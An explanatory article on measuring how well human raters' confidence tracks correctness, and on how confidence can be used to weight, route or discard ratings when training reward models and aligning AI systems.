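A developer can measure a rater's general level of confidence in a few minutes, but needs hours to measure how well that confidence tracks correctness. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* found that average confidence had a test-retest reliability of 0.86 in a 40-trial game that 120 volunteers played 15 times over eight weeks.

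Asking raters for their choice and their confidence in a single response may make the M-ratio more reliable. In the studies that Guggenmos analyzed, its reliability averaged 0.83 when people gave both at once and 0.51 when they stated their confidence afterwards. The studies differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence that the single response caused the difference. A rating form could use this design with four buttons, from "A, sure" to "B, sure", as long as the labels refer to confidence and not to how much better one answer is.

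### Fitting a group of raters together

The M-ratio can take implausible values when there are few ratings per person. Among people with at least 400 ratings and reasonable accuracy, Guggenmos found that 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5.

Hierarchical fitting, which Stephen Fleming introduced for meta-$d'$ in 2017, reduces this problem by estimating all raters together. It assumes that their true M-ratios follow a common distribution, and pulls each estimate toward the group average, with the noisiest estimates moving most. A simplified version of the calculation is

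$$\text{new estimate} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(x - m)$$

where $m$ is the group average, $\tau$ is the spread of true values, and $x$ and $s$ are the rater's own estimate and its standard error. If the group average is 0.87 with a spread of 0.30, a rater with an estimate of 1.50 and a standard error of 0.40 moves to 0.87 + 0.36 × 0.63 = 1.10.

*Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control* used the method to compare the same people under three drug conditions. The researchers wanted more statistical power, a better account of the uncertainty in group averages, and a way to avoid "edge corrections". Analysts add these small numbers when a rater has no confident mistakes, for example, because $z(0)$ is minus infinity.

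Hierarchical fitting suits questions about groups, such as whether doctors' confidence is more informative than crowd workers', but it adds little information about any one rater. In Guggenmos's analysis of real data, it didn't noticeably improve the reliability of individual scores, and it made them depend more on task performance, so that they fell by 0.19 per unit of $d'$ instead of 0.08. Scores from separate fits also aren't comparable, because each depends on its group's average. For individual scores from fewer than 600 ratings, Guggenmos suggests replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1.6 with 1.6.

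### Measuring confidence in bits

Another group of measures avoids the assumption that impressions follow bell curves. Peter Dayan's meta-$I$ is the amount by which knowing a rater's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the rating is right:

$$\text{meta-}I = h(\bar a) - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,h(a_b), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For Rater 2, the uncertainty is $h(0.80)$ = 0.722 bits without the confidence ratings and 0.6 × 0.469 + 0.4 × 0.934 = 0.655 bits with them. Meta-$I$ is therefore 0.067 bits, or about 9% of the original uncertainty. Rater 1's meta-$I$ is 0.

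Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, tested this and several related measures on a task in which people matched faces. One of them, meta-KL, compares the confidence a rater gives when right, $P$, with the confidence given when wrong, $Q$:

$$\text{meta-KL} = \sum_b P_b \log_2 \frac{P_b}{Q_b}$$

Rater 2 scores 0.675 × log₂(0.675/0.30) + 0.325 × log₂(0.325/0.70) = 0.43 bits. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a slightly different number, so Fitousi adds the two values to get a symmetric measure, meta-J, which is 0.85 bits here.

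These measures work with any set of confidence labels, ordered or not, so a rater who says "sure" mainly when wrong can score as well as one who says it mainly when right. Fitousi accepts this because such a rater does distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but a developer would have to check separately which of the two "sure" tends to go with. The maximum meta-$I$ also depends on accuracy. It is 0.72 bits for a rater who is right 80% of the time and 0.29 bits for one who is right 95% of the time.

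Fitousi found that the new measures tended to agree with each other and with established ones. That suggests they measure something similar, but not that they are more stable from day to day.

Fitousi generalizes meta-$I$ to tasks with more than two answers and gives several expressions for it as if they were equal, but one of them also counts the information that the rater's choice carries about the item. If the two kinds of item are equally common and the rater errs equally often on both, that expression would give 0.28 bits instead of 0 for Rater 1's constant "80%".

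### A model with two sources of error

An M-ratio above 1 is puzzling, because it seems to mean that a rater beat the ideal observer. Mamassian and de Gardelle point out that the M-ratio doesn't come with an account of how people arrive at their confidence, so such values are hard to interpret. Their confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model supplies one. In their example, someone judges whether dots are moving left or right. The evidence behind the person's confidence is

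$$w = \frac{\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s - \theta}{\sigma_s} + \varepsilon_c$$

Here $\mu$ is the true strength of the motion, $\varepsilon_s$ is the error in the person's first impression, $\sigma_s$ is the typical size of that error, and $\theta$ is the cut-off for the choice. Confidence noise, $\varepsilon_c$, is extra error that affects only confidence and makes it less accurate than the choice. The boost, $\alpha$, is how much confidence draws on information that the choice didn't use, which makes confidence more accurate. At $\alpha = 0$, confidence depends on the first impression alone, and at $\alpha = 1$, that impression's error doesn't affect it.

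A rater who chooses the unsafe warfarin answer and then remembers the drug interaction while moving to the confidence question would have a boost. In one of Mamassian and de Gardelle's simulated cases, a person with moderate confidence noise (0.5) and a small boost (0.2) has an efficiency of about 1.3, because the extra information more than offsets the noise.

A researcher needs at least three confidence levels, or items of several known strengths, to separate noise from boost. Unlike the M-ratio, the model can properly combine items of different difficulty, but only if the researcher knows each item's strength. This is simple for moving dots, but for two chatbot answers someone would first have to estimate how far apart they are in quality.

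Rahnev tested two other measures based on explicit models and concluded that no alternative clearly outperforms the M-ratio. Rahnev still advises researchers to use more than one measure and not to assume that a ratio below 1 means that information was lost between choice and confidence. Rahnev's and Guggenmos's recommendations rest mostly on quick judgments about dots, letters and patterns. Reading two long answers about a medicine is a different task and could require more or fewer ratings.

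### What counts as correct

All these scores except the confidence level itself require someone to decide which ratings are right. For AI outputs, there are at least four possible standards:

| Standard | What good confidence predicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gold item | Matching a settled answer | Mostly easy items, so few mistakes |
| Later verification | What turns out to be true | Slow, and available only for some items |
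| Expert consensus | Agreeing with the experts | Experts can share a mistake |
| The rater's own repeat | Making the same choice again | A consistent bias counts as correct |

Later verification, where it exists, is the most convincing standard of correctness. A developer can run a program that a chatbot wrote, or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. But whether a rating gets verified often depends on the rating itself. Hainguerlot and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who gets a decisive answer about a possible tumor only after surgery. If surgeons operate only on patients whom the radiologist flags, the radiologist's confident "no tumor" judgments are never tested.

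People may also underrate their own performance when they get no feedback. In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019) had 29 people alternate between pairs of short visual tasks and then choose the one they thought they had done better on. Their bonus depended on their results in the chosen task. People were equally accurate with and without feedback, but they chose tasks without feedback less often, and even tended to prefer a hard task with feedback to an easy one without it. Raters of AI outputs seldom learn whether they were right, so they may underrate themselves too, although the experiment measured how people judged their performance on a whole task, not their confidence in single answers.

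Expert consensus is available for more items, but errors in the experts' labels make good raters look overconfident. Suppose a rater choosing between two answers is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence. If the experts' labels are independently wrong on 10% of items, the rater will match them on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items and will appear overconfident by eight percentage points solely because of the label errors.

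For a question of taste, the only sensible standard may be the rater's own answer when asked again. Confidence is then a forecast of whether the rater would choose the same answer next month, and a developer can score it like any other forecast. A rater who always picks the longer answer and is always certain would get a perfect Brier score of 0.

### How consensus rewards conformity

The easiest standard of correctness to obtain is the majority vote of the other raters, but it can give a good rater a very bad score when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose most raters are right on 80 of 100 questions about medicines, but wrong on 20 that involve a drug interaction they don't know about. A pharmacist gets all 100 right, and is 90% sure on the ordinary questions and 99% sure on the interactions. Scored against the majority, she is marked wrong on exactly the 20 questions where she is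 surest, so her AUROC2 is 0, the worst possible value. A rater who always picks the majority answer with 95% confidence gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025 against the majority, but 0.18 against the truth.

Koriat found that people tend to be surer of popular answers, so the distortion also affects ordinary raters. Fitousi cites this as a reason not to tie measures of confidence to accuracy at all. In the earlier example, where each rater draws on five considerations and the majority is wrong on 20% of items, the same confidence ratings have an AUROC2 of 0.74 when scored against the majority and 0.59 when scored against the truth. A developer with only the majority vote would greatly overestimate how well confidence tracks correctness.

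When raters are scored against the majority answer, leaving the rater's own vote out of that majority is a minimum precaution. If three raters all answer by coin toss, each one matches a majority that includes their own vote 75% of the time. But leaving the vote out doesn't help a pharmacist who is right when the other raters are wrong. If the developer also pays or promotes raters according to these scores, raters will do best by guessing what the others think and reporting high confidence in it.

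### A proposal for debate judges

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that people can judge arguments about questions they couldn't answer alone. An untested proposal from 2025 would apply meta-$d'$ to these judges. They would mark each smaller claim in the debate as true or false, state their confidence, and then pick a winner. $d'$ would measure how well a judge tells true claims from manipulative ones, and the M-ratio would measure how well the judge's confidence reflects that ability. These measures could distinguish a judge who followed the argument from one who picked the right winner for bad reasons.

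In the proposal, judges would assess claims one at a time, so a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct and a $d'$ of 2 to about 84%. The proposal gives about 75% for a $d'$ of 1, which roughly fits pairwise comparisons instead. The M-ratio doesn't measure calibration, so the proposal is also wrong to treat an M-ratio of about 0.8 as good calibration. Rater 1, for example, is perfectly calibrated but has an M-ratio of 0.

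The practical obstacles are larger. If a debate contains 20 claims, a judge would need 20 debates to reach 400 ratings, and claims from the same debate vary in difficulty and depend on each other. Someone also has to know which claims are true. Researchers can use questions with known answers in an experiment, but the judges' scores might not carry over to the questions debate is meant for, which have no known answers.

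## Using confidence to weight, route or discard ratings

A developer who collects confidence ratings can count confident votes for more, send doubtful items to someone else, or throw doubtful ratings away.

### The best weight for a vote

Suppose raters choose independently between answers A and B, and the developer knows the probability $p_i$ that rater $i$ is right. If A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and each vote for B divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

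$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A is better})}{P(\text{B is better})} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is +1 if rater $i$ votes for A and −1 if they vote for B. The developer picks A if the sum is positive. No rule is right more often, because this one picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes. A rater who guesses gets a weight of 0, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

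Three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41:

| Rater 1 | Raters 2 and 3 | Probability | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Both right | 0.324 | Right | Right |
| Right | One right | 0.432 | Right | Right |
| Right | Both wrong | 0.144 | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Both right | 0.036 | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong | At least one wrong | 0.064 | Wrong | Wrong |

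The majority is right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90%. The weighted vote follows rater 1, and overruling that rater would take six raters with an accuracy of 0.6, all voting the other way. The weights don't have to be exact. *Casting votes of antecedents play a key role in successful sequential decision-making* explains that any weights that give rater 1 more than half of the total lead to the same decisions.

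### Overconfidence and shared errors

Developers seldom know $p_i$, so they may use stated confidence instead. If rater 2 claims to be 95% sure every time but is still right only 60% of the time, that rater's weight becomes 2.94, more than the other two raters' weights combined. The weighted vote then always matches rater 2's, and its accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, well below the simple majority's. A rater who claims to be 100% sure gets an infinite weight.

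Overconfidence does less harm if all raters are overconfident to the same degree. If all three raters double their log-odds, so that 90% becomes 99% and 60% becomes 69%, the sum of their log-odds doubles but the same answer wins, so the group is too sure of its answer but no less accurate.

Shared errors are harder to correct. If one rater is right 80% of the time, two others are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the weighted vote is right 83% of the time. But if the two weaker raters always give the same answer because they use the same shortcut, accuracy falls to 70%. The formula counts both of their votes in full, though the second adds no information, so they outvote the better rater whenever they disagree with that rater.

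In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) give the example of radiologists who diagnose a patient from the same X-ray. A poor image affects all their opinions, so they can't be fully independent. Raters comparing two chatbot answers are in a similar position because they all read the same texts.

### One weight per rater or one per rating

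A developer can compare a rating with the same rater's other ratings, or compare one rater with another. These comparisons depend on different things:

| Weighting | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, with a fixed weight each | All of a pharmacist's votes count for more than a crowd worker's | Each rater's accuracy on similar items |
| Within a rater | The pharmacist's "sure" votes count for more than her "unsure" ones | Metacognitive sensitivity |
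| Both at once, from stated probabilities | Any "90% sure" vote counts the same, whoever gives it | Calibration for every rater, plus sensitivity if weights are to vary within a rater |

Fixed weights can be based on each rater's accuracy, estimated from gold items or with the Dawid-Skene method, so raters don't have to state their confidence. Using confidence instead to choose whom to trust is risky. *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance* reports that selecting people who were confident on one set of questions sometimes sharply lowered the group's accuracy on another. This may be because some of those people solved a few of the first questions by chance.

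Giving more weight to a rater's more confident ratings can help even when all raters are equally accurate. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, calculate the range of group accuracy for three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time. If their confidence never varies, the group is right 78.4% of the time. At the other extreme, each rater knows the answer to 40% of the questions, guesses on the rest, and can tell which is which. The group then has to guess only when none of the three knows the answer, which happens on 0.6³ = 21.6% of questions, so it is right 89.2% of the time.

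Developers can also rescale confidence ratings, for example so that each rater has the same average and spread. This removes differences in confidence that come from how boldly people use the scale, but also any that reflect how much they know. In an experiment on pairs of people, *Does interaction matter?* found that this adjustment slightly helped pairs with similar ability and slightly hurt pairs whose ability differed a lot.

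### People who share their confidence

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied how pairs of people combine their judgments. Participants saw two brief displays of six striped patches, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person decided alone which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer.

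The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, $s$, by how steeply their choices changed with the contrast. Their best-fitting model assumes that people tell each other how strong their impression is relative to their own noise. The pair's sensitivity is then

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two equally sensitive people together are 1.41 times as sensitive as either alone. But if the weaker member's sensitivity is less than about 41% ($\sqrt{2} - 1$) of the stronger member's, the pair does worse than the stronger member alone.

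The experiments fitted this prediction. Fifteen pairs whose members had similar ability outperformed their better member. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly made the display harder to see for one member on some trials, and the pairs no longer had a reliable advantage. Most of the pairs below the 41% limit did worse than their better member. In further experiments, pairs still gained when they talked but never learned the right answers, but not when they learned the right answers and could share only their choices.

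The loss arises because the pair shares how sure each person feels, whereas a log-odds vote uses how accurate each person is. With the correct weights, such a vote never does worse than its best member. If one person is right 90% of the time at a given contrast and the other 60%, the vote always matches the first person's answer. The weaker person's impressions are mostly noise, but the noise is sometimes strong enough to make that person feel sure. In the model, the pair gives equally strong feelings the same weight whoever has them, and is right only 86% of the time. A pharmacist and a crowd worker who compare how sure they feel could make the same mistake.

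People don't need to talk to gain from each other's confidence. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, gave the same task to 38 people working alone, paired them afterwards, and took the more confident answer on each trial. Those answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Koriat then used two other tasks, comparing the lengths of lines and the areas of shapes, with some items that most people got wrong:

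| Items | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Most people wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

On the misleading items, the less confident answer was the better choice. A developer can't use this without already knowing which items mislead most raters.

Koriat also had people repeat the tasks a week later and took the more confident of each person's two answers. On items that most people got right, this raised accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points over the average of the two sessions. A person tends to make the same errors both times, so choosing between their two answers improves accuracy less than choosing between two people's answers.

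Meyen and Sigg's team tested the full log-odds rule with 21 students in groups of three. The students judged whether a stream of red and blue disks came from a fair coin or a biased one, and each saw a different stream, which kept their errors independent. Combining their answers by log-odds gave the answer that the evidence favored in 76.2% of trials, compared with 66.7% for a majority vote. However, the researchers designed half of the trials to make the two rules disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary items. In *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, by contrast, confidence-weighted rankings were no better than unweighted ones, apparently because confidence didn't reliably predict correct answers.

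### From votes to training

These experiments measured the accuracy of a group's answers, and it is an open question whether the same weighting would improve an AI system trained on people's ratings. In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute asks whether weighting training signals by raters' confidence can improve alignment. It suggests giving less weight either to a rater's less confident choices or to raters who are less well calibrated. It also asks whether pooling several raters' confidence-weighted responses would help.

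The second version could give less weight to the more useful raters. In the previous section, Rater 1 was perfectly calibrated but always "80% sure", while the equally accurate Rater 2 was overconfident but right more often when more confident. Three independent raters like Rater 1 would reach the right answer by majority vote 90% of the time, compared with 92% for three like Rater 2 if their confident votes counted for more. Correcting Rater 2's confidence therefore makes more sense than reducing that rater's influence.

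AISI's question excludes matters of taste, because it concerns outputs whose quality somebody could establish in principle. It also assumes that the AI system knows more about the task than its raters do. Weighting ratings by confidence might be most useful in that situation, but raters may also be most likely to share a mistake there. Koriat's results suggest that when they do, weighting by confidence would make the training signal worse.

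### Soft labels and margins

Reward models usually learn from hard labels, which treat each rater's choice as certain. A soft label replaces the choice with a probability $q$ that A is better. With $d = r_A - r_B$ as the gap between the two scores, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$-q\ln\sigma(d) - (1-q)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = q$, or when the gap $d$ equals $\ln(q/(1-q))$. A label of 0.6 pulls the gap toward 0.41 and a label of 0.9 pulls it toward 2.20, the same numbers as the vote weights. A hard label for A pushes the gap up without limit.

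A label $q$ pushes the gap $d$ with strength $q - \sigma(d)$. If the gap is 0.8, the model predicts A with a probability of 0.69. A hard label of 1 then pushes the gap up with strength 0.31, a label of 0.7 has almost no effect, and a label of 0.6 pushes the gap down. If a doubtful choice instead gets a hard label with less weight, it still pushes the gap up, but less strongly.

The value of $q$ can come from the split among several raters or from one rater's confidence, and these measure different things. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) interprets the preference probability as the share of a population that prefers A, with each rater's label as a random draw. If three of four raters choose A, a rough estimate is 0.75. A single rater's confidence doesn't estimate that share, since a rater can be sure of an answer that most people would reject.

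Using confidence as the soft label $q$ can also count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on a certain kind of pair and always say "80% sure". With hard labels, the ratings split 80–20, and a model trained on many such pairs learns a gap of 1.39. With soft labels, the average label is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the gap shrinks to 0.75. This matters little if all gaps shrink alike, but it would distort a dataset in which only some labels are soft.

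Preference strength can enter training as a margin. Meta used this method for Llama 2 in 2023, with the loss

$$-\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

In one version, the margin $m$ fell by one with each grade of the preference scale, from 3 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". If the reward model scores the preferred answer 0.8 higher than the other, the loss is 0.37 with no margin and 2.31 with a margin of 3, so training pushes the scores further apart when raters see a large difference. Meta reported that margins made its reward model for helpfulness more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference.

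A developer who asks about confidence and preference strength separately can use confidence to set $q$ and strength to set $m$. For two answers that differ only by a typo, $q$ would be close to 1 and $m$ would be 0. If a rater is only 60% sure which of two paracetamol doses is dangerous, $q$ should be 0.6, however large the difference between the answers is. Llama 2's lowest grade sets $m$ to 0 in both cases, but leaves $q$ at 1 even when the rater is unsure.

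### Experiments with weighted training data

Recent studies have tested weights that are not based on raters' stated confidence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability statistically and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. This method also gives less weight to controversial comparisons, where disagreement may reflect real differences in what people want.

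*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead uses the model's predictions to decide which labels to trust. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The new method keeps full weight on every label that matches the model's prediction and adjusts only the others. Even when the researchers flipped 10% to 30% of the labels, the resulting chatbot's answers won more often than those of a chatbot trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. But artificial flips may be easier to detect than human errors that most raters share. If a model has learned a shared error, its predictions will match the wrong labels, and the method will leave them at full weight.

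*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) comes closest to testing confidence itself. A small language model labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a larger model on only the labels with the highest confidence. On a measure the paper calls gold reward accuracy, the larger model scored as follows:

| Training labels | Harmlessness data | Helpfulness data | Combined data |
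|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, most confident 30% | 72.3 | 70.1 | 67.7 |
| Small model, all | 67.4 | 66.8 | 65.9 |
| Human, all | 66.2 | 66.4 | 64.4 |

Discarding 70% of the labels improved the result on all three datasets. But the confidence ratings came from a model, and these figures compare filtered AI labels with unfiltered human ones, so they can't show that people know which of their own labels to discard.

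None of these experiments answers AISI's question. A direct test would collect a choice and a confidence rating from each person, then train three reward models, one with equal weights, one with confidence weights, and one with the same confidence weights in shuffled order. If the confidence-weighted model beat the equal-weight model but not the shuffled one, the benefit would come from uneven weights, not from the information in the raters' confidence. The test items would need expert labels and should include some that most raters get wrong.

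### Routing by an AI system's confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used confidence to decide who should judge each item. The items were 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, each to be judged accurate or inaccurate. Skilled human raters supplied the reference labels. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid judgments that matched its most common one. Separately, 475 online participants fact-checked the sentences.

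When the AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the researchers replaced its verdict with the human majority's. This happened on 280 items:

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 items |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with doubtful items sent to people | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

Routing the 280 doubtful items to people improved accuracy, even though people were less accurate than the AI rater overall. On these items, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%. The items make up 14.6% of the set, so the 10.8-point difference raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points.

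The study routed items using only the AI rater's confidence. Human raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", but the researchers counted that answer as wrong and didn't use it for routing. The study therefore supports routing by a model's confidence, but not by a person's.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it was among the best on these same items, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. Some of the improvement from showing evidence may come from practice, because that experiment was open to people who had taken part before. In a later round, people working alone were right 82.7% of the time, and showing them evidence no longer helped. Also showing them the AI rater's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

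Li and Steyvers work out that such a threshold should be the confidence level at which the AI is no more accurate than the person who would take over. A less accurate AI can then be the better partner if its confidence is a better guide to when it is right. For example, a person might be right 70% of the time, however confident the AI is. If an AI is right on 85% of items but always equally confident, the person never takes over, and the pair is also right on 85%. A second AI is right on only 80% of items, but it is right on 98% of the 60% it is more confident about and 53% of the rest. If the person takes the rest, the pair is right on 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70% = 87% of items.

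### Discarding doubtful ratings or asking more people

Developers could also discard ratings when the rater is unsure. This risks the same selection bias as letting raters skip, because the missing ratings are mostly from hard items. It also discards more ratings from cautious people. A pharmacist might say "75% sure" about judgments she gets right 95% of the time, while a crowd worker says "90% sure" and is right 70% of the time. A cut-off of 80% would remove the pharmacist's ratings and keep the crowd worker's.

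A common reply is that the developer can keep the unsure items and send them to more raters. Suppose raters are unsure about 300 of 1,000 items and right on 65% of those. What this achieves depends on who the extra raters are and whether the items are misleading:

| What the developer does with the 300 items | Extra ratings | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first rating | 0 | 195 |
| Adds four similar raters and takes the majority | 1,200 | 229 |
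| Asks one expert who is right 90% of the time | 300 | 270 |

If the items mislead most people, so that each rater is right only 40% of the time, adding four similar raters reduces the number of correct labels from 120 to about 95. Sending doubtful items to people who know more is therefore safer than sending them to more raters like the first. But neither approach helps with items on which raters are confidently wrong, because nobody sends those for a second opinion.

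An AI system may be able to identify some of the disputed items before anyone rates them. Broukhim and colleagues found that AI-generated ratings helped predict how much people would agree about a pair of answers, and suggest using them to pick out ambiguous pairs. A developer could then assign nine raters to those pairs and fewer to the rest. On a question of taste, the extra raters may never agree, but a 5–4 split can still be used as a soft label of 0.56, which keeps the pair in the training data without training the reward model to treat either answer as clearly better.
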